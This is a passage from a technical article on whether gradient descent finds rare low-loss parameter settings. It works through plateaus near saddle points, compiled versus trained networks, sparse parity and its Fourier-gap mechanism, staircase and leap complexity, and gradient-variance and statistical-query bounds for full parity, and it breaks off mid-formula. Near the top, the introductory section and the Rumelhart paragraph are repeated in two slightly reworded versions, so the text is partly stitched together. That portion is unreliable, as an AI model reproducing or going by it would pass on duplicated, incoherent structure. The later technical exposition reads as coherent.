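# Whether gradient descent finds rare parameter settings that would lower the loss

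## What the inference says and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all the weights, and it determines which function from inputs to outputs the network computes. Training is a search among these settings. It starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Almost all modern networks, including large language models, are trained with some form of gradient descent, which shifts every weight a little at each step, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest.

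People often predict what a network will learn without considering how gradient descent searches for parameter settings. They argue that some setting would give the network a certain ability, that this ability would lower the training loss, and that training will therefore produce it.

The existence of a setting with low loss does not guarantee that training will reach it, because training starts elsewhere in the space of settings, moves in small steps and stops when the computing budget runs out. The argument therefore needs the further premise that when good settings of this kind exist, gradient descent reaches them from an ordinary random start with the steps and data available.

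David Rumelhart and colleagues supported this premise some forty years ago. They conceded that they could not guarantee a solution for every solvable problem, but reported that in practice "the error propagation scheme leads to solutions in virtually every case" (quoted in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, 2026).

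## What the inference says and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A parameter setting is a choice of values for all the weights, and each setting makes the network compute a particular function from inputs to outputs. Training is a search among settings that starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Almost all modern networks, including large language models, get their weights from some form of gradient descent, which shifts every weight a little at each step, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest.

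People who want to predict what a network will learn often reason from where gradient descent would end up, without considering how it would get there. They argue that if some parameter setting would give the network a certain ability, and that ability would lower the training loss, then training will produce it.

The existence of a low-loss setting does not imply that training will reach it. Training starts at a different setting, moves in small steps and stops when the compute runs out. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, when good settings of this kind exist, gradient descent reaches them from an ordinary random start with the steps and data available.

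The premise goes back at least to David Rumelhart and colleagues, some forty years ago. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) quotes them as saying that they could not guarantee a solution for every solvable problem, but that in practice "the error propagation scheme leads to solutions in virtually every case". Error propagation is the method that computes the slopes for gradient descent. They were generalising from the problems they had tried, so their claim may not extend to a new one.

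### How the search moves and where it stalls

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope, by the slope times a small constant called the learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step estimates the slopes from a small random batch of the data, which makes the path noisy. Theorists often study gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time in gradient flow corresponds roughly to the number of gradient descent steps multiplied by the learning rate.

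A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end at different parameter settings, so the answer to whether training finds a particular setting is often the fraction of seeds that lead to it.

A local minimum is a parameter setting that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, and it often occurs near a saddle point. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) describe training runs whose output appears stationary for a long time and then changes rapidly.

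Gradient descent can get trapped in local minima, and small networks do have them. Yarotsky (2024), in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, reviews evidence that the risk of getting trapped grows as the number of parameters shrinks, while large models offer more directions of escape. But a large network can still fail. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that combines its inputs through a tree of multiplications. They proved that every local minimum is a global one if its weights are as small as the function it computes allows. Yet gradient descent can't efficiently learn parity (whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd), even though these networks can represent it. This follows from a statistical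 query bound, which limits any learner that works from noisy averages over the data. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points can be the obstacle instead. Around a half-learned parity of n inputs, a move of size d lowers the loss by no more than about d to the power n/2.

### Representable, reachable in principle, reached in time

A function is representable if some parameter setting of the given network computes it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) formally defines this as a correct function existing within the class, whether or not anyone could discover it from data. The restriction to a class matters because every task has some correct function. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose class is too small to fit even their training examples, so their failure is not evidence of how well gradient descent searches.

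A representable function is reachable in principle if gradient descent would find it given unlimited time. It is reachable, without the qualifier, if gradient descent would find it within a stated budget of steps and data. Only this stricter sense supports a prediction about an actual training run because, as Rawal and DeWeese point out, whatever has not emerged when the budget runs out is absent from the final model.

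The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws finer lines in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), a notebook entry with eight gradations:

1. The model class contains the function exactly.
2. The class contains arbitrarily close approximations to it.
3. With the true data distribution, the function is the unique minimiser of the expected loss.
4. The expected loss has no minimum in the class, but functions whose loss approaches the lowest possible value also approach the true function.
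5. With finite data, the minimisers of the average loss converge on the true function as the data grow.
6. Some algorithm delivers estimates that converge on it.
7. Some tractable algorithm does.
8. Gradient descent itself does.

The items up to the fifth take the best setting as given. Shalizi jokes that "argmin", the symbol for "whichever setting minimises this", is a theoretical statistician's way of saying "that's not my problem". The three-step argument starts from something like the first or third item and concludes with the eighth. Even the eighth concerns convergence as data accumulate, so it doesn't specify the budget.

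A 1999 theorem by Maiorov and Pinkus gives a network with a fixed number of weights that can approximate any continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. But Yarotsky proves that when a sufficiently smooth model has fewer parameters than the target has dimensions, gradient flow from a fixed start must miss some targets in every neighbourhood, however small. Yarotsky also proves that a specially designed model with only two parameters can learn nearly all targets drawn from a given finite-dimensional distribution, so what gradient flow can reach depends on the model's design as well as its capacity.

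### How researchers show that a setting exists

Approximation theorems are the oldest way to show that good weights exist. Some of the proofs construct the weights, but none involve training. In *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, Chen and Moore (2025) construct weights with zero loss for networks whose layers are wider than the number of training examples, and add that gradient descent might still fail to find them. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) and *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) include the same warning about their own existence proofs.

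A more concrete route is to write the weights directly. Neural compilation turns an ordinary program into parameter values that make a network run it. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights from plain-language descriptions, with no training data. They proved that 12 of 15 small networks were exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a single constant was corrected. One network, with 31,298 weights, checks the Luhn digit used to detect typing errors in card numbers and is correct on all 10¹⁶ possible strings.

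For ten of the tasks, they also trained the same architectures by gradient descent and saw five classes of failure. They have theorems for two of these. The first is a failure of the data. If an input never switches on during training, more data of the same kind cannot teach the network what that input means. The second concerns search, because for Luhn-type checksums the gradient carries exponentially little information about which checksum is correct.

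Writing a solution into a network's parameters proves that the solution exists for that network, but not for others. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports grafting exact six-digit arithmetic into two pretrained language models, with 99% and 100% accuracy. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples reached 42% and 62%. But Sah widened the models to make room for the circuits, so the exact settings belong to larger networks than the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning also lasted only 400 steps. The comparison therefore does not show that ordinary training misses a solution that exists in the network being trained.

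The remaining way to show that a setting exists is to reach it by training. If one run reaches a setting when given easier examples first, or extra targets for intermediate results, that setting exists for every other run of the same architecture. This works even for networks too large to wire by hand, as long as the help changes the training without changing the task or the network.

### Compiled and trained solutions to the same tasks

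Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compared the two kinds of solution directly in graph neural networks, where each node of a graph holds a list of numbers and updates it using its neighbours' lists. They trained networks on three textbook algorithms, with at least 128 runs to gauge the role of chance, and compiled two of them, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, into weights. Breadth-first search explores a graph layer by layer, and Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly improving its distance estimates. The third algorithm, depth-first search, follows one path to its end before backing up.

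| Algorithm | Compiled version | Trained, mean score | Trained, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | yes | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | yes | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| Depth-first search | no | 11.8% | 21.0% |

The scores in the table come from graphs larger than any in training. On the sizes they had trained on, the networks scored about 99% for all three algorithms. This weakens the table as evidence of failed search, because a network that gets nearly everything right on its training data has little loss left for the exact algorithm to remove. The 99% scores therefore undermine the claim about lower loss at least as much as the claim about search.

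Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that gradient descent best learns algorithms that can run in parallel, though they call this hypothesis preliminary. They controlled for the obvious confounders. Breadth-first search still scored 92.9% when they made its training traces as drawn-out as a sequential algorithm's, and depth-first search stayed at 11.7% with simplified traces. But they had no compiled version of depth-first search, so their experiments leave open whether the network could represent it on large graphs at all.

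Their smallest networks give a cleaner test. A compiled solution needs only about 500 parameters, so they trained networks of that size with 1,024 different seeds. The compiled weights score perfectly, while the best trained network reached 99.6% on breadth-first search and 59% on Bellman-Ford. Changing the architecture to make the compiled solution easier to express raised the best Bellman-Ford score to 89%.

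The solutions also differ internally. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, with single numbers carrying essential quantities such as a distance, while trained weights spread the work over many numbers. The trained networks' attention patterns, which show which neighbours each node reads from, resembled the real algorithm's only in the early rounds. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training from compiled weights, the average scores fell to about 81% and 82%, with large differences depending on the order of the data. A network can give every right answer and still have some loss left, and following the gradient of that loss in noisy steps may lead away from the exact program. The existence of a solution therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent would stay there, even if it started there.

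### What "rare" means, and what it leaves open

A rare setting is one that a random draw of the weights would almost never hit. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied the region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where the model behaves almost identically. Training reached this region, but they estimated that a random draw from the model's starting distribution would land there with a chance of about one in 10 to the power 360 million. Other regions may hold equally good models, so the chance of drawing any good model may be higher.

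Gradient descent could find rare settings that lower the loss because it does not draw at random, although one account of learning, the volume hypothesis, holds that training favours low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their size. A rare setting can be easy to find by following the slope. Suppose 100 weights must each come within 0.01 of a target value between −1 and 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. A uniform draw from that range succeeds about once in 10²⁰⁰ tries. Under gradient flow, the slope for each weight depends only on that weight's error, so the weights approach their targets independently, and all 100 come within 0.01 in little more than five units of time.

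### A product of k weights

The opposite happens when the weights help only in combination. Let the output be the product of k weights, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_k)²

The slope for any one weight is −(1 − output) times the product of all the *other* weights. If every weight starts at the same small value w, they stay equal, and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = (1 − wᵏ) · wᵏ⁻¹ ≈ wᵏ⁻¹ while the output is small.

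The time for each weight to grow from a to b is then ln(b/a) when k = 2, and (a^−(k−2) − b^−(k−2))/(k − 2) when k is 3 or more. Rawal and DeWeese use the same calculation to introduce their theory. Starting at 0.01 and ending at 0.5:

| k | Output at the start | Growth rate of each weight at the start | Time until each weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 3.9 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 98 |
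| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 4,998 |

Every step lowers the loss, and no local minimum blocks the way. Progress is slow because the start is close to the saddle point where all the weights are zero, and how fast each weight can change is limited by the others. With a learning rate of 0.01, reaching the solution takes roughly 400 steps for two weights, 10,000 for three and 500,000 for four. A run of 20,000 steps would therefore reach the solution for two or three weights, but for four it would end on the plateau, with a loss curve that looks flat.

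The solution is also not rare. Four weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 have a product within 0.1 of 1 about once in 22 tries, so random guessing over that range would do much better than gradient descent from the small starting point.

Real networks show a version of the same delay. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) derives an escape time for deep linear networks. If the starting weights have scale α, this time grows as log(1/α) with two layers and as α^−(L−2) with L layers when L exceeds 2. Rawal and DeWeese extend the law to smooth nonlinear networks, but find that the escape time depends on the number of layers that start small rather than the total depth. Their law also assumes that the target correlates linearly with the inputs, which gives the first layers a signal to amplify. Without that correlation, escape can take far longer.

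### The questions for each case

To judge the three-step argument for a particular ability, one needs to know:

- Does a setting with the ability exist in this network, and does it lower the loss on this training data?
- Is there a usable gradient towards it from where training starts?
- How long does the search take?
- How many seeds succeed?
- What change of data, format or supervision alters the outcome?

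For the product of four weights, setting every weight to 1 gives zero loss, so a solution exists. The initial gradient points toward it but is tiny, and gradient flow takes 4,998 units of time when each weight starts at 0.01. Starting each weight at 0.1 cuts this to 48 units. Giving each weight its own target removes the plateau, because it turns the product back into a sum of separate errors. If the starting weights have random signs, the seed also matters, because half of all draws begin with a negative product and gradient flow must first shrink the weights until the smallest one changes sign.

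## Sparse parity: a rare setting that gradient descent finds

Sparse parity is a product problem in which a network must also find out which factors to multiply. Each input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, which is their parity if −1 stands for a one. The same k bits determine the label for every string, but nothing in the data marks them. The task is called sparse because k is much smaller than n.

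### Why it looks like a search without clues

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate subsets. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄. Multiplying the two gives x₃x₄, because x₁ and x₂ each appear twice and cancel. This product is +1 on exactly half of all strings, so the guess agrees with the label half the time. A guess with no correct bits, such as x₇x₈x₉, also agrees half the time. All 19,599 wrong subsets score 50%, so testing them one at a time never shows which are close to the correct one, which scores 100%.

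Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one. The hard part is computing which one it is. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly. With even a small rate of random errors, researchers believe that the number of steps must grow as n to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

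Good parameter settings exist. The product of the k relevant bits depends only on their sum and changes sign each time the sum moves by 2, so a network can solve the task by adding up the relevant bits, ignoring the rest and passing the sum through a zigzag function. An ordinary two-layer network can do this with k hidden neurons, and a single neuron is enough if its activation function is a sine wave. But these settings are rare. The irrelevant bits nearly always dominate the output of a randomly initialized network, so the chance of starting near a solution shrinks exponentially with n.

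### Fifteen architectures that learn it

Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary training solves small instances. They tried 15 architecture configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-wave responses, and a "PolyNet" that multiplies k weighted sums of the input. Every training step used fresh random strings, so the networks could not memorise a training set.

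The experiments covered strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, subsets of 2, 3 and 4 bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. Each combination had 25 runs at each of four learning rates. In every combination, for at least one learning rate, at least 20% of the runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 strings within 100,000 steps.

Five successes out of 25 at the best of four learning rates is a low bar. Meeting it shows that ordinary training can find a solution, but a single run could still fail. Larger batches made success much more reliable. Two-layer networks with the minimum of k hidden neurons and a small transformer met the bar only with batches of 16 or more. Some runs of the minimum-width networks ended at settings that did not solve the task.

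On these small instances, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. This is close to the statistical query bound, which the next section explains. Most of the loss curves had a long plateau and then a rapid drop.

### Evidence against blind random search

The measured times grow far more slowly with n than the exponential time a random search over weights would take, even though a random search would also be expected to produce a flat curve followed by a sudden drop.

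A random search over subsets of k bits is harder to rule out, because it would also take about nᵏ tries. But each try would be equally likely to succeed, so about 49,000 of a million runs would finish within a twentieth of the average time. Barak and colleagues did a million runs and saw no successes near the start.

If gradient descent were searching at random, widening the network would speed it up, because each hidden neuron could try something different. The experiments covered widths from 1 neuron to 3 million, with 1,000 runs per setting, and convergence time stopped improving at large widths. Extra width mainly removed the slowest runs. Convergence time depended more on the starting weights than on the random data. Runs that started from the same weights but used different data took similar times to converge, while runs with different starting weights took widely different times.

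The networks' success with noisy labels rules out another explanation, that they carry out Gaussian elimination. That method fails when some labels are wrong, but the networks still beat chance and sometimes reached 100% accuracy.

However, when Barak and colleagues increased n further with a constant learning rate, the exponent for the growth in training time rose, so extrapolating from short strings underestimates how long training takes on long ones.

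### How the first gradient identifies the hidden bits

A neuron's response correlates slightly with many different products of bits at once, so it can provide information that testing whole subsets cannot. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If all its weights start at 1 and n is odd, the neuron is initially active exactly when the majority vote of the bits is +1.

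For simplicity, let the loss be minus the label times the output. The slope for weight i is then minus the average of the label times xᵢ, counting only the strings on which the neuron is active. This average depends on whether bit i is one of the hidden bits:

- If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels one factor of the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits.
- If bit i is irrelevant, xᵢ adds a factor and makes a product of k + 1 bits.

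Each slope thus measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a product of k − 1 or k + 1 bits. Mathematicians call these correlations the Fourier coefficients of the majority function. The vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. For even k and odd n, the coefficient for the shorter product is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large. Their formulas give the following sizes for strings of 51 bits:

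| k | Slope on a relevant bit | Slope on an irrelevant bit | Ratio | Examples needed for the noise to fall to the size of the relevant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 49 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 15.7 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 9 | 93 million |

Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so the average over B examples fluctuates by about 0.7/√B, which gives the last column. Identifying the bits reliably takes somewhat more data. The number of examples needed grows as n to the power k − 1, apart from logarithmic factors. The clue is present from the first step, but for large k it is too faint to detect with a realistic amount of data.

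If k is odd, as in the example with three hidden bits, a majority vote has no correlation with those products. The neuron then needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, which makes the vote lopsided and the correlation nonzero.

A wider network can compensate for a less precise gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that one suitably designed neuron can identify any k-bit parity from a single gradient measurement, if the measurement is precise enough. A network with built-in detectors for every product of k − 1 bits can use a coarse measurement, and the precision it needs does not depend on n, the number of input bits. For a parity of three bits out of 50, those detectors require 3,675 hidden units.

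### What the theorem assumes

Barak and colleagues turned this mechanism into a proof for two-layer ReLU networks. Training starts with one very large step, in which weight decay, which shrinks the weights, is strong enough to erase their starting values. This leaves the first layer proportional to the measured gradient, so the relevant bits have much larger weights than the others. The rest of training adjusts only the output layer, which is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima.

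The theorem requires all of these conditions:

- k is even, and n is odd and larger than about k⁴.
- The starting weights are random signs, in a symmetric arrangement that makes the initial output zero.
- The network has at least about k · 2ᵏ hidden neurons, because only a few start with a helpful combination of signs on the relevant bits.
- The loss is the hinge loss, which penalises outputs that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero.
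- Each batch contains about nᵏ examples.

With a batch that large, a single step identifies the whole subset. The experiments succeeded under much less favourable conditions, including batches of one example and starting weights drawn from other distributions. Extending the proof to these conditions would require showing that Fourier gaps exist for functions other than the majority vote. Barak and colleagues did exact calculations on short strings and found gaps of similar size for many random starting weights. For a sine-wave neuron, the gap grew during training. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the same mechanism operates more widely.

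### Progress that the loss does not show

With small batches, each step uses a very noisy estimate of the gradient, but the errors tend to cancel over time. If the true slope on a weight is β, t steps move the weight by an amount proportional to βt, while the noise adds only about √t. The weights on the relevant bits therefore eventually grow larger than those on the irrelevant bits. Until then, the loss hardly changes because the irrelevant bits dominate the output.

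Barak and colleagues showed this hidden progress by plotting the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. During the plateau, this distance grew clearly faster than it would have from noise alone. They suspect that the power law worsens for long strings because the neuron's weights move while training is still averaging out the noise, which changes the gradient being estimated.

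The plateau can be analysed exactly in a simplified PolyNet. This network divides the string into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. On average, only the weights on the relevant bits change. They grow like the weights in the opening section's example of a product of k weights, but without slowing near the target.

Suppose there are four blocks of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. The irrelevant bits in each block add up to a random number of typical size 10, so the relevant weight has to become fairly large before it affects accuracy. In gradient flow, the error falls below 49% only when the relevant weights reach 5, and by then 96% of the training time has passed. For three or more blocks, this share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

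Networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and a polynomial activation instead of a ReLU showed no plateau, and their error started to fall immediately. Many separate plateaus can also add up to a smooth loss curve. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) trained networks on a mixture of sparse parities, some more frequent than others. The loss on each parity dropped sharply at its own time, but the combined loss declined over a period 22.6 times as long as the median drop.

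*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites proofs of hidden progress for sparse parity and for networks trained to imitate another network. But *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a plateau where the usual measures showed little sign of the coming improvement. The network fitted its training examples long before it could handle new ones, a delay known as grokking. Its weights changed little after early training, and the pattern matching the correct parity rule appeared in its hidden layers only around the time that accuracy on new examples improved. Some other measure might have revealed progress earlier, but a flat loss curve alone is no reason to expect that the network will find a solution.

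### Staircases: adding stepping stones to the target

Emmanuel Abbe and several co-authors have studied which changes to the target make the hidden bits easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced targets in which long products build on shorter ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, then compared these two:

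- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both targets depend on the same three hidden bits and contain the same three-way product. A linear method, which only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features, needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the sum from on the order of n examples, but cannot learn the product alone from that few.

To see why, take one neuron with a smooth response and small weights, early in training. The growth rate of w₁ depends on the average of the target times x₁ times the steepness of the neuron's response. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, multiplying by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, and the steepness correlates with x₂x₃ only in proportion to w₂w₃. If the target also contains x₁ by itself, multiplying by x₁ produces a constant 1, which gives w₁ a signal that does not depend on any other weight. The same calculation for the other weights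 gives these leading terms, up to constants:

| Weight | Growth rate for x₁x₂x₃ | Growth rate for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

If all three weights start at zero, they stay there with the single product. With the staircase, w₁ starts growing immediately, which makes w₂ grow, and together they make w₃ grow. The weights at time t are then t, t²/2 and t⁴/8, so all three reach 0.5 by about t = 1.4, regardless of the string's length.

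A typical starting weight is about 1/√n rather than zero, so the single product eventually escapes the region near zero. The formula from the opening section gives √n − 2 units of time for its weights to reach 0.5, which is 8 units for 100 bits and 98 for 10,000.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to n is enough only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. They call this the merged-staircase property. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it, because the network can find all four bits from the single-bit terms before learning their product. But x₃x₄ introduces two bits at once in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, so that target doesn't have the property. The property is also sufficient, except for certain symmetric targets whose coefficients balance so exactly that a random choice would almost never produce them.

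The simpler products in a staircase change the labels, so learning a staircase is a different task from learning the parity it contains. Labels that record only the final product don't help the network learn the intermediate ones. To predict from this theory whether a network will learn a complex ability, we need to know whether learning its simpler parts also lowers the loss on the training data.

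### Leap complexity: the largest jump sets the time

Many targets fall between a full staircase and a single product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measured where a target falls by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term introduces four new bits.

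They conjecture that SGD takes about n^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. For the product of three bits, noise from individual examples forces the learning rate down to about n^(−3/2). Dividing the waiting time of about √n by this learning rate gives about √n · n^(3/2) = n² steps.

The effect of the stepping stones is much larger for longer products. With six hidden bits out of 50, the conjecture gives these step counts, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

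| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 50⁵ ≈ 310 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 50² = 2,500 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 50 |

One added term cuts the time by a factor of about 125,000, even though the network still has to learn the six-way product.

Abbe and colleagues tested the prediction on strings of 100 bits with a network of 300 hidden neurons. Their target had four terms: the first bit, and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in four drops with plateaus between them. The network learned the first term after roughly n steps, the next two after about n³ steps each, and the last after about n⁴. These step counts match the prediction for jumps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 bits.

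Their proof covers a narrower case. It assumes inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of bits, a two-layer network, training one layer at a time, and a rule that keeps the first-layer weights from growing too large. The terms must also be nested, with jumps of at least two. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still calls the corresponding lower bound for ordinary networks a conjecture, proved only under specific assumptions. The paper uses the same theory to explain why partial answers help in training. If the target is a product of three bits and a partial answer reveals one of them, only a two-bit parity remains, which can be learned from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string.

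The step counts are also for training that uses each example once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would reduce the number of examples needed to about n^(L/2), or n if that is larger. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the exact amount of data neural networks need to begin finding the relevant directions is still unknown.

### Extensions in 2026

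The idea of a leap also applies to targets that are not sums of products. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) considers a network that must reproduce the sum of two ReLU neurons with different weights. The direction midway between the two neurons has leap 1 and gives a clear signal from a random start. The direction that separates them has leap 2 and gives a weaker signal, so the network learns what the neurons have in common before it learns how they differ.

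Most of the earlier theory assumes that only a small, fixed number of bits matter. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) removed this restriction in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* for what they call hierarchical staircases, where each long product combines a few shorter ones that are also in the target. An eight-bit example is the sum of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, the products of the first four and the last four bits, and the product of all eight. Each layer of a deep network can combine products from the layer below, so the products can double in length with every layer.

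They proved that networks whose depth grows as the logarithm of n can learn such targets in polynomial time. Networks of any fixed depth cannot approximate the deepest of these targets if their weights are not too large, their response functions are smooth and their width is at most polynomial in n. The proof covers a procedure that trains one layer at a time and updates each weight separately, so it does not establish that ordinary SGD would succeed. At each layer, the procedure tests combinations of the products it has already found and discards those absent from the target. If an intermediate product is missing from the target, the procedure cannot build the longer products that depend on it.

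## Full parity and long compositions: settings that gradient descent does not find

In full parity, the label is still the product of a hidden subset of the bits, but the subset can have any size. A string of n bits then has 2ⁿ candidate subsets, and a typical one contains about half of the bits. Gaussian elimination still finds the subset quickly if the labels have no errors.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a good parameter setting for this case too, in a two-layer ReLU network with about 3n/2 hidden neurons. As in the sparse case, the network adds up the hidden bits, ignores the rest and responds to whether the number of ones is even.

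They then trained networks of this kind with 10n hidden neurons, more than six times as many as the solution needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings grew longer. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

### Why every target gives almost the same gradient

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained this failure by asking how much the gradient depends on the target. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, h(x) the correct label, and the loss half the squared error. The slope for weight j is then

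average of (p(x) − h(x)) · gⱼ(x),

where gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The average of p(x)gⱼ(x) is the same for every target. Only the average of h(x)gⱼ(x) depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how strongly the label correlates with gⱼ.

Let H be a family of targets with values +1 and −1 that have no correlation with one another. Any two different parities meet this condition. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared correlations of gⱼ with all members of H add up to no more than the average of gⱼ². For a randomly chosen member, the expected squared correlation is at most that total divided by the size of H. Summing over all the weights gives

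variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / (number of targets in H),

where G² is the average of the sum of all the gⱼ². The derivation holds for any architecture, so adding width or depth can only change G.

The square root of this bound limits how far the gradient typically deviates from its average over all targets:

| Family of targets | Number of targets | Typical deviation, at most | Examples needed for the noise to fall to this size |
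|---|---|---|---|
| Parities of 3 bits out of 50 | 19,600 | G/140 | 19,600 |
| All parities on 30 bits | 2³⁰ | G/32,768 | 1.1 billion |
| All parities on 100 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ G | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last column again compares the signal with the sampling noise, which here is about G/√B for B examples. For the sparse subsets, a moderate amount of data is enough to detect the deviation. For 30 bits, the sampling noise hides it. For 100 bits, even unlimited data would hardly help, because 2⁻⁵⁰ is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, which is about 2⁻⁵³ of a number's size, and most networks train with lower precision.

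Suppose two runs start from the same weights but have different parities as their targets. They receive almost the same gradient, so they move to almost the same place, and this repeats at each step. They end with nearly identical networks, so they cannot both have learned their targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of information in the gradient, rather than to local minima or saddle points. The same problem affects targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of many real-valued inputs.

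### Counting queries

Statistical query bounds use the same geometry. A statistical query learner has access only to averages over the data, not to individual examples. It can query the average of any function of an input and its label, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches roughly fits this description, because each slope is an average with sampling noise and rounding errors.

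When labels are +1 or −1, any such function is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies the label by some function b(x). If the query only takes values between −1 and 1, at most 1/τ² members of H can have a correlation with b larger than τ. For all other members, the answer could be the one that random labels would give. That answer rules out at most 1/τ² targets, so finding the right one takes roughly τ²|H| queries.

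With a million examples per query, the tolerance is about 1/1,000, so each query can rule out up to a million targets. A single query might be enough for the 19,600 sparse subsets. The learner needs about 10²⁴ queries for all parities on 100 bits.

### From a weak signal to a proof of failure

A small variance does not by itself prove that stochastic gradient descent will fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, because each gradient depends on its example's label and enough labels determine the subset. Averaging the gradients over many examples removes most of this information, and a little noise hides the rest.

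Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a failure result for gradient descent with noise. Their version caps the size of each slope and adds a small random amount to every weight at each step. They compared training on the real target with training on junk labels, which are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. If the target is a random member of a family, the chance of a correct prediction exceeds one half by at most

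(J/σ) · (1/m + C)^¼.

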